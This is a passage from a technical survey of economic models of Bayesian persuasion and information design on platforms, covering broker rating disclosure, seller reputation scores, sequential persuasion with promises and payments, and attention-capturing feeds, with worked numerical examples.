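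In Best and Quigley's account, each client had previously seen only the advice the broker gave her, so the broker was like a seller with a full but noisy record. Once clients could see the overall share of "buy" calls, they could hold the broker to a quota. A quota fails for a seller that meets its buyers one after another, because the seller can use up its "buy" calls early, but a broker that advises many clients at once cannot do this. If the broker does not mind which clients buy, it is willing to give those calls to the clients with the best prospects.

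The figures come from earlier studies, whose results are less clear-cut. Barber, Trueman and colleagues (2006), in *Buys, holds, and sells*, examined 438,000 recommendations on more than 12,000 firms by 463 brokers, according to the University of Michigan's *Stock buy recommendations from brokers who seldom give such advice fare better*. They found that the share of "buy" ratings rose from 1996 to 2000 and then fell steadily from mid-2000, two years before the rule. They attribute the fall at least in part to the rule. But LeCompte's summary of the study puts the peak at 74 percent, so nearly half of the total decline came before the rule.

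Other changes came at about the same time. Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009) confirm in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* that optimistic recommendations became rarer and more informative, but they report that many brokers also switched from five rating levels to three. Ten large brokers were also subject to the Global Settlement, an agreement with regulators over conflicts of interest between their research and investment banking. Madureira (2004) found that ratings became less optimistic overall, but the big change was at those ten firms.

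This pattern suggests that the settlement mattered a great deal, but it does not rule out Best and Quigley's explanation, because a quota also works better for a broker with many clients. The studies reviewed in the US Government Accountability Office's *Securities Research* (2012) link better recommendations to the settlement and the new rules together. None of this evidence isolates the effect of publishing the distribution.

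There is better evidence that the published figures were useful to investors. Stocks upgraded to "buy" by brokers that rarely gave that rating did better than stocks upgraded to "buy" by brokers that gave it often. LeCompte puts the difference between the brokers with the lowest and highest shares of "buy" ratings at half a percentage point a month.

Best and Quigley are cautious about the comparison. Real brokers give advice over time and care which clients buy, and the 2002 rule counts recommendations regardless of how the stocks performed. Best and Quigley tentatively suggest a coarser rating, a review period known only to the broker and the regulator, and a limit that takes results into account. They expect that the rule helped brokers, but say it could have helped or harmed clients.

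### Controlling what the seller knows about users

A platform also knows a lot about its users and can choose how much of this to tell sellers. *Reputation-based Persuasion Platforms* (Arieli, Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2024) studies a platform that uses this choice, along with the threat of suspension, to maximize its users' average welfare.

In their numerical example, half of all products are good. Any user loses 1 from a bad product. A cautious user gains 0.1 from a good one, and an eager user gains 0.7. A cautious user therefore follows recommendations only if the seller recommends at most 10 percent of bad products, while an eager user tolerates up to 70 percent. The platform knows each user's type, but the seller knows only the overall mix.

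Suppose that 30 percent of users are cautious. If the seller recommends 10 percent of bad products, everyone follows its advice and it makes a sale with probability 0.55. If it recommends 70 percent of them, only the eager users follow, but the probability of a sale rises to 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595. The seller therefore chooses the second option. Cautious users then ignore its recommendations, and eager users gain nothing on average.

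The platform can improve on this by sorting users into two groups and telling the seller which group each user is in. Out of every 100 users, it puts all 30 cautious ones and 55 of the eager ones in the first group, and the other 15 eager users in the second. In the first group, the seller earns 0.55 per user whether it aims at the cautious or the eager users, and the model assumes that it aims at the cautious ones. The 55 eager users in that group gain 0.3 each, so the average gain over all users is 0.165. The seller still earns an average of 0.595 per user, the same as when it couldn't tell users apart.

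To find such groups in general, Arieli and colleagues treat the share of bad products that a seller recommends as a price. Like a shop that raises its price, a seller that recommends more of them earns more from each user who still follows its advice but loses the cautious users. The platform's problem then matches one that Dirk Bergemann, Benjamin Brooks and Stephen Morris solved in 2015, when they showed how to divide a market so that consumers gain as much as possible from a monopolist's pricing.

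When users keep arriving, the platform can also require the seller to be completely honest after one of its signals. If the seller recommends a bad product after that signal and the user buys it, the platform permanently suspends the seller, who then earns only 0.1 per round elsewhere.

Let V be the seller's payoff per round while it remains on the platform, and δ the weight it puts on the next round relative to the current one. A lie gains one sale today and costs V − 0.1 in every later round, so the seller stays honest if

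δ/(1 − δ) × (V − 0.1) ≥ 1, that is, V ≥ 0.1 + (1 − δ)/δ.

The platform faces a trade-off because demanding more honesty reduces what the seller earns by staying, and therefore what the seller loses if the platform suspends them.

Arieli and colleagues prove that a simple policy is optimal. The platform puts some users in a group to which the seller must tell the truth, and divides the rest exactly as it would in a single encounter with that mix of users. To find this policy, the platform first chooses the split between the honest group and the rest that gives the seller the lowest payoff at which it still prefers to obey. It then applies the market-division method to the remaining users. Arieli and colleagues consider only policies that stay the same over time, arguing that identical users should not be treated differently because they arrived on different days.

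| Platform's policy, with 30 percent cautious users | Seller's payoff | Users' average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the seller nothing | 0.595 | 0 |
| Divides users into groups, with no threat | 0.595 | 0.165 |
| Also demands honesty towards some users, δ = 0.7 | 0.529 | 0.231 |
| Demands honesty towards everyone, δ of at least 0.714 | 0.5 | 0.26 |

Arieli and colleagues found in a numerical search that the honest group contained a larger share of cautious users when the seller was less patient, which they regard as a loss of fairness. In this example, the platform could avoid that loss without changing the average gain. At δ = 0.7, it could put a random 70 percent of users in the honest group and divide the rest as usual.

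A seller that makes many sales a day will easily put a weight of more than 0.714 on its next sale, so impatience is unlikely to be the main obstacle to honesty on a large platform. Detection is a more serious problem, because the basic model assumes that the platform always finds out when a user has bought a bad product. Arieli and colleagues say that their analysis can allow for errors in this feedback, but if a mistaken complaint could trigger permanent suspension, every honest seller would eventually be suspended, whereas the aggregator's bad ratings expire.

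### Scores that miss most lies

A seller of refurbished phones may hide a defect that the buyer never notices or does not report. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Arcaklioglu and Eksin, 2026) studies a platform whose score records only detected lies.

The score r lies between 0 and 1, and buyers read it as the probability that the seller will admit that a bad unit is bad. The score moves a small fraction ρ of the way towards 1 each time the seller makes such an admission, and the same fraction of the way towards 0 each time someone detects a lie. Good units and undetected lies leave it unchanged.

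Suppose that the seller lies about a share u of its bad units, and that each lie has a probability g of detection. For each bad unit, the score rises by ρ(1 − r) with probability 1 − u and falls by ρr with probability gu. It settles where these two movements balance:

(1 − u)(1 − r) = gu × r, which gives r = (1 − u)/(1 − u + gu).

With u = 0.5 and g = 0.3, the score settles at 0.5/0.65, or about 0.77, although the seller is honest about only half of its bad units. The share of good units affects how quickly the score reaches this value, but not the value itself. The score would settle at the seller's true honesty rate, whatever that rate was, only if every lie were discovered.

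In Arcaklioglu and Eksin's main example, 30 percent of units are good, and buyers differ so that the share who follow a recommendation equals their belief that the unit is good. A seller that recommends every good unit and lies about half of the bad ones recommends 65 percent of its units. Buyers who take its score of 0.77 at face value think it lies about only 23 percent of the bad units, so after a recommendation they believe the unit is good with probability 0.65. The seller therefore makes a sale in 0.65 × 0.65 = 42.25 percent of rounds.

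Buyers who know the detection rate can work out the true lying rate. Their belief is then only 0.46, and the sales rate falls to 30 percent, the same as for a seller that never lies or always does. Sales here are proportional to buyers' beliefs, and Bayes plausibility requires correct beliefs to average back to the prior of 30 percent. If buyers correct the score but their purchases are not proportional to their beliefs, the seller does best either by always being honest or by lying about every bad unit, depending on how cautious the buyers are. In the slow-score limit, the seller gains nothing by managing its score in any other way.

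The seller's whole advantage therefore comes from buyers who misread the score. Arcaklioglu and Eksin assume that buyers misread it, citing evidence that platform ratings run high. They do not claim that this behavior is an equilibrium. Best and Quigley's buyers also see an incomplete record, but they understand how the aggregator produces it, so on average it does not mislead them.

A platform that knew the detection rate, g, could correct the score by counting each detected lie as 1/g lies, but g is hard to estimate because undetected lies leave no trace. Better detection also reduces the seller's gain from managing its score, from 0.12 sales per round when 30 percent of lies are detected to 0.07 at 50 percent and 0.02 at 80 percent.

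### Building up trust and spending it

Arcaklioglu and Eksin prove that if a seller's score adjusts slowly, holding it at the best single level is at least as good for the seller as repeatedly being honest until the score is high and then lying until it is low.

When the seller lies about a bad unit instead of admitting the defect, it gains a chance of a sale, but gives up ρ(1 − r) of score that it would have earned and loses another gρr on average. All three amounts depend only on its current score, so at each score the seller trades sales for small changes in credibility at a fixed rate. A seller whose score rises from 0.6 to 0.9 and falls back to 0.6 therefore gives up sales at each level on the way up and regains the same amount on the way down.

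A seller whose score cycles therefore earns a weighted average of what it could have earned by holding the score steady at each level it passed through. In the main example, the best level is 0.77, which brings in 0.4225 sales per round, while cycling between 0.6 and 0.9 averages about 0.415. The seller can profit once by permanently running down a high score, but over a long enough period this adds almost nothing to its average.

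On a real platform, the score moves in larger steps. Arcaklioglu and Eksin show that any extra gain is at most proportional to ρ. In simulations where each recorded event moved the score 5 percent of the way, the seller came within 0.2 percent of the best possible payoff by lying whenever its score was above a cutoff and telling the truth whenever it was below.

The argument assumes that switching between honesty and lying costs nothing. If a seller pays a fixed cost each time it switches, perhaps because it has to change its marketing, it prefers to switch less often and let the score move over a wider range. In the simulations, a cost of 0.005 sales per switch made no difference. A cost of 0.01 led to a range of 0.05, and at 0.02 or more the seller chose the widest range the simulations allowed, 0.10. A seller that can lie at random at a constant rate avoids the cost and has no reason to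 cycle.

Seasonal demand is a stronger reason to build up trust and then use it up, because credibility is worth more when demand is high. Arcaklioglu and Eksin simulated demand that varied by up to 50 percent above and below its average. A cycle timed to the season raised the seller's demand-weighted sales by 5.4 percent when a season lasted 200 rounds and by 1.3 percent when it lasted 400, with almost no gain at 1,000. The best plan was to build up the score while demand was rising, let it peak a quarter of a season before demand did, and use it up when most buyers were in the market.

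## Users who look ahead and choices that shape later rounds

On many platforms, what a user does today affects the choices she faces tomorrow. A driver who takes the road an app recommends reaches a different junction than if she had taken another road, and a shopper who buys a printer comes back for ink. Nearly all the models so far leave out this effect. A *Markov persuasion process* includes it by letting the probability of each state tomorrow depend on both today's state and the user's action.

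In *Bayesian Persuasion in Sequential Decision-Making*, Gan, Majumdar and colleagues study a version in which both sides see the current state, such as the driver's position. Only the sender sees a further fact, new every round, such as how congested each road is.

When today's choice affects later rounds, the message that is best for the sender today can lower its total payoff, even if the user is myopic. Suppose the seller from the single encounter meets the same myopic buyer on two days, with a new unit each day. The buyer can afford only one purchase, and a sale earns the seller 1 today or 2 tomorrow. The greedy policy makes a sale with probability 2/3 today and, if the buyer still has her money, with probability 2/3 tomorrow, so its expected payoff is 2/3 + 1/3 × 4/3 = 10/9. If the seller instead says nothing today, the buyer keeps her money, and the seller's expected payoff is 2/3 ×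 2 = 4/3. If the buyer could afford two purchases, the days would be separate problems and the greedy policy would be best.

Finding the best policy is still a routine calculation. In each state, the recommendation rules that a myopic user will obey form a set bounded by linear constraints, like the triangle for the seller and buyer in the single encounter. The sender picks one rule from each state's set, and the value V(s) of being in state s satisfies

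V(s) = max over obedient rules of [payoff now + δ × average of V(next state)].

This is again a linear program, and the time needed to solve it grows only moderately with its size. The method works because whether a myopic user follows advice in one state does not depend on the sender's policy in any other state. In simulations by Gan and colleagues, the sender did much better by giving the best advice than by staying silent. It did almost as well as if it had chosen the user's actions itself, except when the two sides' interests conflicted.

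According to *Markov Persuasion Processes with Endogenous Agent Beliefs* (Iyer, Xu and Zu, 2023), Wu and colleagues (2022) study a similar process with a fixed number of rounds, in which the sender has to learn how the process works.

### What users know about the past

Iyer and colleagues drop the assumption that users see the current state. A new, myopic user arrives each round, and her prior (what she believes before hearing from the platform) depends on how much she knows about earlier rounds. It also depends on the platform's policy, because past recommendations led to actions that changed the state. The prior is therefore *endogenous*, meaning that the model determines it.

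In a ride-hailing version of their example, one of two districts, A and B, is busy each hour. A driver wants to go to the busy one, but the platform wants her in B regardless. The busy district switches with probability 0.8 if the last driver went to B, and with probability 0.2 if the last driver went to A.

Suppose drivers know nothing about past hours. The platform sends everyone to B, and under this policy B is busy half of the time. A driver who knows only that long-run share is just willing to go, so drivers always go to B, as the platform wants.

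Now suppose that each driver knows where the last one went and which district was busy. Her prior that B is busy is either 0.8 or 0.2. At 0.8 she goes to B without any persuasion. At 0.2 the platform can get her there at most 40 percent of the time, by the same calculation as in the single encounter. Under the best policy, the higher prior occurs in one hour out of five, so drivers go to B in 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 52 percent of hours. They pick the busy district 80 percent of the time, up from 50 percent.

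Iyer and colleagues prove that the sender never gains when users know more of the history, because it can always tell uninformed users the history and so do at least as well as with informed ones. If users see events only after a delay, the sender's best payoff lies between what it gets when users know the full history and what it gets when they know none, and it rises with the length of the delay.

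Both extremes reduce to linear programs. When users know nothing, some optimal policy does not depend on the past, and when they know everything, some optimal policy depends only on the current state and the previous round's state and action. The cases in between are much harder, and Iyer and colleagues leave open whether an optimal policy exists for them. They show that if the delay is long enough, a simple policy that does not depend on the past persuades everyone and earns the sender close to what it could get from users who know nothing.

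### A user who thinks about the next page

A plan that works well on a myopic user can fail on a far-sighted one. In an example by Gan and colleagues, recast here as a shopping site, a user on the first page chooses between two offers. One is right for her and the other is wrong. Each is equally likely to be the right one, and only the site knows which it is. The right offer gives her and the site 1 each, while the wrong one gives her −1 and the site 0. She can also take a sure gain of 0.1, which gives the site 0. Choosing either offer takes her to a second page, where she can accept a deal worth 0.1 to her and 10 to the site, or go back to the first page. Both the user and the site give each step half the weight of the one before.

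If the user is myopic, the site should tell her which offer is right. She takes it, then accepts the deal on the second page, and the site earns 1 + 10/2 = 6. A far-sighted user who expects honest advice on the first page turns down the deal and goes back, because returning is worth 2/3 to her and the deal only 0.1. She moves between the pages forever, and the site earns 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3.

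The site could make its advice worse, so that she has less reason to return. If it names the right offer 10 percent of the time and picks at random otherwise, she accepts the deal and the site earns 5.55. The site could instead always name the right offer on the first page, recommend the deal on the second, and threaten to stop all advice if she ever disobeys. Under that threat she accepts the deal, and the site earns 6 again.

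Gan and colleagues turn this threat into a general method. They first solve the problem for a hypothetical user who plans ahead but expects no further advice, which is as easy as the myopic case. They then add the threat of silence and prove that a far-sighted user who does expect further advice will obey the resulting policy. The threat keeps her from disobeying in order to get better advice later, but the method does not use later advice as a reward for actions she would otherwise refuse.

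### Paying with tomorrow's information

Suppose a user meets the seller on two days and gives both days equal weight. Each day the seller offers a new unit, and the quality of one is independent of the other. On day one the seller recommends the unit regardless of its quality. A user who buys on this advice loses 1/3 on average, so a myopic user would refuse.

The seller therefore makes her an offer. If she buys today, then with probability d it will tell her the truth about tomorrow's unit. Otherwise it will use the best one-shot policy, which is worth nothing to her. If she refuses today, it will tell her nothing tomorrow. The truth is worth 1/3 to her, since she buys only if the unit is good, so she accepts if

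−1/3 + d × 1/3 ≥ 0.

The seller has to set d = 1. It then makes a sale for certain on day one and with probability 1/3 on day two, for an expected total of 4/3 sales. It would earn the same by using the best one-shot policy on both days, so it gains nothing from the promise.

Suppose her stakes double on day two, so that she gains 2 from a good unit and loses 2 from a bad one, while a sale still earns the seller 1. Learning the truth is then worth 2/3 to her, so d = 1/2 is enough. The seller earns 1 on day one and, on average, 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/2 on day two, for a total of 3/2.

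A bad sale earns the seller 1 on either day, but the user loses 1 on the first day and 2 on the second. The promise lets the seller move its bad recommendations to the first day, when they hurt her less. When the stakes are equal, a bad recommendation hurts her the same amount on either day. In this way, a shop could push poor phone cases on a customer who relies on it for honest advice about phones. Over the two days, she is still no better off than if the shop had told her nothing.

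The order of the days matters. If the high-stakes day came first, the seller would want to be honest that day in exchange for the buyer accepting a probably bad unit on day two. But by then the buyer would already have benefited from the honesty and would have no reason to buy, so the seller would again get only 4/3. The promise also requires the seller to commit across rounds.

Promises can also help the sender when every round is the same. *Learning to Design Information* (Li and Lin, 2025) gives an example with three states, which have probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The user gets 1 if her action matches the state and 0 otherwise. The sender gets 1 if she takes the first action, 1/2 for the second and 0 for the third. The best one-shot policy gives the sender 0.7 and the user 0.5, which she could also get by always choosing the third action.

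Over two rounds with a fully patient user, the sender can get an average payoff of 0.775. In the first round, it always recommends the first action, so the sender gets 1 and the user gets only 0.2. In the second round, it gives much better advice, so the sender gets 0.55 and the user gets 0.8.

The sender gains here because some of the user's wrong actions are more useful to it than others. In the third state, the first action gives the sender 1 and the second gives it only 1/2, while either one lowers the user's payoff by 1. In a single round, the user stops obeying if too many recommendations of the first action are wrong, so the sender has to use the less profitable mistake for the rest. A promise lets the sender use the more profitable mistake more often. The seller in the earlier example needs unequal stakes because it can exploit only one kind of mistake, a bad sale.

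Li and Lin show that when a fully patient user faces many rounds, the sender's average payoff approaches the most it could earn from any advice that leaves her, on average, at least as well off as no advice. Individual recommendations no longer have to be worth following on their own. In the three-state example, this limit is 0.85. For the seller with equal stakes, it is 2/3, the same as in a single encounter.

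If the user is somewhat impatient, the sender cannot delay her reward for long, because a reward delayed by n rounds has to be 1/γⁿ times as large, where γ is the weight she gives each round relative to the one before. The sender therefore alternates between exploiting and compensating her. At γ = 0.7 with 20 rounds, the sender averages about 0.73.

### Why the policy has to remember

In Li and Lin's model, the sender needs very little memory. Because the states are independent, its policy depends only on the round number as long as the user has always obeyed. This no longer holds when the user's actions affect the state.

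Bernasconi and colleagues illustrate this with a ride-hailing platform and a distant airport. Some drivers reach the airport with a paying passenger, while others would have to drive there empty. A driver will make the empty trip only if she expects good advice when she arrives, but the platform wastes the same advice on a driver who was already paid for the trip. In their example, the best policy based only on the driver's current location earns the platform 25, while the best policy based on both her location and how she got there earns 30.

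Policies that ignore the past are also very hard to optimise. Bernasconi and colleagues prove that coming within a certain fixed percentage of the optimum is *NP-hard*, meaning that a fast general method for doing this would also give fast solutions to a large family of problems that have no known fast solution.

The proof can be pictured as a network of pages joined by links. The platform wants some users to take a first step, but they will do so only if every link they might land on next has a page with honest advice on at least one end. Other users arrive at a random page, and the platform profits from them only where its advice is uninformative. A platform that cannot tell the two groups apart therefore needs the smallest set of honest pages that touches every link. Finding that set is the vertex cover problem, a standard hard problem in computer science. A platform that remembers how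 each user arrived can avoid the problem by giving the first group honest advice on every page and the second group uninformative advice.

Gan and colleagues show that, when the interaction has no fixed end, finding a nearly optimal policy remains NP-hard even if memory is limited to the most recent rounds, whatever the fixed length of that memory.

### Replacing the history with a promise

Bernasconi and colleagues use the term *promise-form* for a policy that replaces the history with a promised payoff. The promise is the least payoff the user can expect from now on if she keeps following the recommendations. In each round, the sender chooses its recommendation based on the current state, its private observation and the current promise. It then sets a new promise for each state that might come next.

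The policy has to meet two conditions in every round. The first is honesty:

average payoff now from obeying + average of the next promises ≥ the current promise.

The second is obedience, which has to hold for every recommendation:

payoff now from obeying + next promise ≥ payoff now from another action + later payoff without any advice.

Neither condition depends on anything beyond the next round. If the sender is honest in every round, each promise is worth what the sender claims, so the user can rely on it without working out the rest of the policy. Bernasconi and colleagues prove that some promise-form policy earns the sender as much as the best policy that uses the whole history.

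To find one, their algorithm starts from the last round and works backwards. For each state and each possible promise, it records the most the sender can earn while keeping that promise. It then moves back one round and uses these figures to account for how making each promise would affect the sender's later earnings.

In the example of the seller whose customer has double stakes on day two, honest advice that day is worth 2/3 to the customer, so the seller can promise her any surplus from 0 to 2/3. The seller gives up half a sale for each unit of surplus it promises, because a bad sale earns the seller 1 and lowers the customer's payoff by 2. A larger promise lets the seller recommend more bad units on day one.

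| Surplus promised for day two if she buys | Bad units recommended on day one | Sales on day one | Sales on day two after a purchase | Total sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 1/6 | 7/10 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 1.40 |
| 1/3 | all | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 1/2 | all | 1.00 | 0.42 | 1.42 |
| 2/3 | all | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.33 |

(In the second row, the seller recommends no purchase 20 percent of the time. It then owes her nothing, and its chance of a sale on day two is 0.67.)

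The best promise is 1/3, which the seller can keep by telling the truth with probability 1/2, as before. Gan and colleagues' threat of silence corresponds to the first row, so it would yield only 4/3 here.

The table considers only five promises, and the algorithm also works with a grid of evenly spaced values. Rounding to the grid may let the user gain a little by disobeying. The sender chooses a tolerance ε for this gain, and the algorithm finds a policy that earns at least as much as the best policy with no tolerance. If payoffs per round lie between 0 and 1, the spacing needed for H rounds is ε/(2H). With 20 rounds and a tolerance of 0.01, there are about 80,000 promises for each state in each round. By comparison, with ten states and two actions, there would be about 5 × 10²⁵ histories.

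One step of the algorithm chooses recommendations and promises together, which is hard if each promise has to be a grid value. Bernasconi and colleagues first let the sender draw its promises at random, which makes the problem easy, and then replace each random promise with its average, rounded down. Because the recorded payoffs are concave in the promise, a fixed promise is at least as good for the sender as a random one with the same average, so this replacement does not reduce the sender's payoff.

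The tolerance may matter more when software acts for the user, because software might detect a gain of 0.01 that a person is unlikely to notice. A real platform would lose money by carrying out its threat never to advise a disobedient user again, so a user who knows this may not believe the threat.

### When the platform can also pay

In Ball's model of a changing state and in Ely and Szydlowski (2020), future information is also a reward for what the receiver does now. Ball solves the problem fully when payoffs are quadratic and the state moves in small random steps. In Ely and Szydlowski's model, a worker chooses whether to work or shirk. Any payment is fixed in advance and comes only at the end, so the employer has to use information to motivate her along the way.

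Platforms can often reward users with bonuses, discounts or coupons as well as information. Luo (2025), in *Paying and Persuading*, asks which reward a sender should use first. In his model, the sender commits in advance to all its messages and payments, and paying the receiver one unit of payoff costs the sender k. He proves that there is always an optimal plan in which the sender pays only as a last resort, once it has committed to revealing the state in every later round. This holds for any payoffs, any common discount rate and any Markov chain that the receiver's actions do not affect.

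Suppose the seller has a new unit each day, with equal stakes, and can give the buyer coupons that cost it half what they are worth to her (k = 1/2). It could recommend every unit and add a coupon worth 1/3 to each purchase, which exactly covers her average loss. Each coupon costs the seller 1/6, so it earns 5/6 a day.

The seller could also divide the relationship into two phases. In the first, it recommends every unit and pays nothing, so it earns 1 a day while she loses 1/3. In the second, it tells her the quality of every unit and gives her a coupon worth 1 whenever she buys a bad one. She now gains 1/3 a day, and the seller earns 1/3 from good units and 2/3 × 1/2 from bad ones, or 2/3 in total. If the two phases carry equal weight after discounting, she breaks even and the seller averages 5/6, as it did under the first plan, even though it pays her only once she is fully informed. If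 coupons cost the seller twice their value to her, it would never use them.

Information costs nothing to send, but an informed user may refuse to do what the sender wants, which can hurt the sender. Luo argues that the sender can tell her more and then pay her just enough to keep acting as she did before. Each unit of benefit she receives this way costs the sender at most k, which is what a plain payment costs. Informing her tomorrow, with payments if necessary, is therefore never worse for the sender than paying her today. He also gives conditions under which, in every optimal plan, the sender uses the promise of information before paying.

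The result requires that the platform can pay the user but not charge her. If it could also charge her, it would do best to sell her full information for what it is worth to her and then pay her to take the action that maximizes their combined payoff.

Luo applies the theory to Uber, which decides what drivers earn and how much they see about a trip before accepting it. In his example, the best plan is a loyalty programme. In the lower tier, the platform uses the best one-shot policy and counts how often a driver accepts rides she would rather refuse. After a random time, it promotes her to a higher tier, where it shows her the full details and lets her turn down bad rides without a penalty. Uber says that the location details it shows drivers depend partly on its loyalty programmes. This fits the model, but a company might also show its best drivers more details just to keep them from leaving.

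### Whether a patient user always helps the platform

Li and Lin prove that when a sender knows the user's belief, the sender's best payoff never falls as the user becomes more patient. This is because a more patient user still obeys any plan that a less patient user would obey. Her patience does not change what she could gain today by disobeying. Greater patience also never reduces what she would lose later, because at the start of every round the rest of the plan is worth at least as much to her as silence from the sender. The sender can therefore keep the same plan and earn at least as much as before.

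The seller whose customer has double stakes on day two fits this pattern. The seller earns 4/3 if the customer gives day two no more than half the weight of day one, about 1.46 if she gives it 80 percent of that weight, and 3/2 if she weighs the days equally. A customer's own payoff need not follow this pattern, and in Li and Lin's three-state example it both rises and falls as she becomes more patient.

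The proof depends on her action having no effect on later states. Suppose that a free trial gains a user 1 today but commits her to paying the platform a fee of 3 tomorrow. A myopic user signs up, but a patient one refuses unless the platform can offer her information worth at least 2. If it can't, it loses the fee it would have collected from a myopic user. Gan and colleagues' two-page site shows a milder version of the problem, in which the policy that works best on a myopic user fails on a patient one, but the platform can make up the loss by threatening to stop giving her information.

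Li and Lin also find that a patient user can hurt a sender that has to learn the user's beliefs, because a patient user has more reason to mislead the sender.

When the state changes by itself, patience on both sides again favours the sender. In Shaiderman's model, where the receiver is myopic, the sender's average payoff cannot exceed the one-shot commitment payoff. Luo shows that the sender's average is at least that payoff when the receiver is far-sighted and both sides become very patient.

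## Using information to hold attention

A seller profits when a user buys, but a platform funded by advertising profits for as long as she keeps looking. She may have come to settle a question, such as which of two phones suits her, and will leave once she has settled it. The platform can show her hardly any adverts if it answers at once, but she won't start looking if she expects no answer. Future information can reward a user for a particular action, and here it rewards her for staying.

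### How long an answer can hold a user

Suppose each phone is equally likely to be the right one. The user gets 1 if she picks the right phone and 0 otherwise, and each round of looking costs her 0.05. After every round she faces a *stopping problem*: she can choose now, using what she believes, or look for another round. She stays only if

expected payoff from her final choice − expected cost of the remaining rounds ≥ payoff from choosing now.

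This *continuation constraint* has to hold after every history at which the platform wants her to stay.

The user is right half of the time without information and always right with the full answer, so the answer raises her expected payoff by 0.5. Each round lowers her payoff by 0.05, so the platform can hold her attention for at most 10 rounds on average. If it holds her that long, she is as well off as if she had guessed at the start.

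Many plans reach this average. The platform could stay silent and give the answer after round 10. It could also give the answer with a 1-in-10 chance after each round, in which case the user expects to wait another 10 rounds however long she has already waited.

| Plan | Average rounds | Chance she watches round 10 | Chance she watches round 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer after round 10 | 10 | 100% | 0% |
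| 1-in-10 chance after every round | 10 | 39% | 14% |
| 1-in-10 chance after each of the first ten rounds, then silence until round 20 | 10 | 39% | 35% |

*Attention Capture* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) shows that the best plan depends on how the platform and the user each value time. If every round earns the platform the same amount, all three plans are equally good. If each further round is worth less than the one before, perhaps because users stop noticing the adverts, the platform prefers a guaranteed 10 rounds to a gamble with the same average, so it should answer after round 10. If each further round is worth more, the platform prefers the gamble, so the 1-in-10 chance is best.

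The continuation constraint limits how far the platform can spread out the waiting times. Answering at once half of the time and after 20 rounds otherwise would also average 10 rounds. But a user who got no immediate answer would then face a 20-round wait that lowers her payoff by 1, for information worth 0.5, so she would leave. The constant 1-in-10 chance of an answer each round spreads out the waiting times as much as possible while never raising her expected remaining wait above 10 rounds.

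The value of the user's time matters in the same way. If it rises as the evening goes on while each round earns the platform the same amount, the platform earns less and less relative to the value of the time she gives up, which again favours a fixed date.

The third plan suits a platform that earns money only from users who reach round 20, where it shows an expensive advert. If the platform instead shows an advert at the end of every fifth round, it should give answers only straight after an advert, for instance with a one-half chance each time. It then shows two adverts per user on average. With a 1-in-10 chance of an answer after every round, it would show only 1.6, because some users would leave between adverts, after spending time on rounds that earned the platform nothing.

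A user often arrives with a hunch. If she thinks one phone is right with probability 0.7, the answer is worth only 0.3 to her, so she will wait an average of 6 rounds for it. A platform that wants to spread out the waiting times can first confirm the hunch with an overall probability of 0.4 and otherwise stay silent. Silence lowers her belief to (0.7 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4) = 1/2, and she will then wait another 10 rounds on average. The overall average is still 0.6 × 10 = 6, but the users who stay are now the ones with the most to learn.

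### Why the platform need not keep promises

The plan to answer after round 10 works only if the platform can commit to it in advance. After five rounds of silence, the user would gain 0.25 by waiting for the answer instead of guessing. The platform could then postpone the answer to round 15, which would use up that gain, and she would still wait. It would have the same incentive to postpone again later, so a user who foresees this never starts.

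The 1-in-10 chance doesn't have this weakness. She is indifferent between staying and leaving in every round, so the platform cannot offer her less without losing her. If it offered no chance of an answer in the current round, she would see that the round was not worth 0.05 and leave. The platform only has to commit to its policy within each round.

A platform that prefers a fixed 10 rounds can get the same protection by revealing information gradually. After round 1, she is 55 percent sure of one phone. Her confidence in whichever phone she favours then rises by 5 percentage points each round, until she is certain after round 10. The favoured phone may change along the way. In round n, from the second on, the new information makes her switch phones with probability 1/(2n), which is 1/4 in round 2 and 1/20 in round 10. These probabilities keep her expected belief after each round equal to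 her belief before it.

At every stage, choosing now is worth as much to her as waiting for certainty. After round 5 she is 75 percent sure, so choosing now is worth 0.75. Waiting for certainty is worth 1 − 5 × 0.05, also 0.75. The platform cannot hold her for more than five further rounds on average from that point, and its original plan already holds her for five. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a platform that wants only attention can always find a plan of this kind.

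### When the user can take in only so much

In the phone example, the user could absorb the whole answer instantly. In *Engagement Maximization*, Hébert and Zhong (2022) assume instead that she can process information only at a limited rate and that the platform earns money for each unit of attention she gives.

Their example again has two equally likely states. She gets 1 for the right choice and −1 for the wrong one, so guessing is worth 0, and each unit of time costs her 2. Messages arrive at random at a rate α, and each correctly identifies the state with probability p. The *attention constraint* is

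α × [H(1/2) − H(p)] ≤ 1, where H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

H is Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and the bracket is the amount of uncertainty that one message removes. The platform can send frequent messages or accurate ones, but not both. Hébert and Zhong interpret this as a choice between breadth and depth, in which a feed can either touch on many topics, one of which is likely to be relevant soon, or cover a few in detail.

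If the user could design the feed, she would choose messages that are right 73 percent of the time and act on the first one. This is worth about 0.24 to her. A platform can hold her attention longer by sending rarer but more accurate messages, and she will still wait as long as waiting is better for her than guessing.

| Messages | Accuracy | Average wait | Gain from a better choice | Cost of waiting | Net value to the user |
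|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her own choice | 73% | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| More engaging | 92% | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Most engaging | 92.4% | 0.42 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |

The second row is Hébert and Zhong's illustration, and the third follows from their formula. If the user had any surplus left, the platform could make its messages a little rarer and a little more accurate without losing her. Hébert and Zhong also prove that, with any finite number of states and choices, a platform that maximises engagement leaves the user no better off than if she had received no information. She is no worse off either, because she can leave at any time.

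The user also ends up more certain than she would choose to be. Hébert and Zhong call these beliefs extreme and connect them with the "rabbit holes" of online feeds. Her confidence is still justified, since nothing in the model deceives her and she is right 92 percent of the time instead of 73. But the extra accuracy is worth less to her than the time she spends waiting for it. She would choose messages this accurate only if she valued her time at 0.8 per unit instead of 2.

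Even the platform cannot make the user completely certain in this example. Absorbing the necessary information would take her 0.69 units of time and lower her payoff by 1.39, more than the 1 she would gain from certainty.

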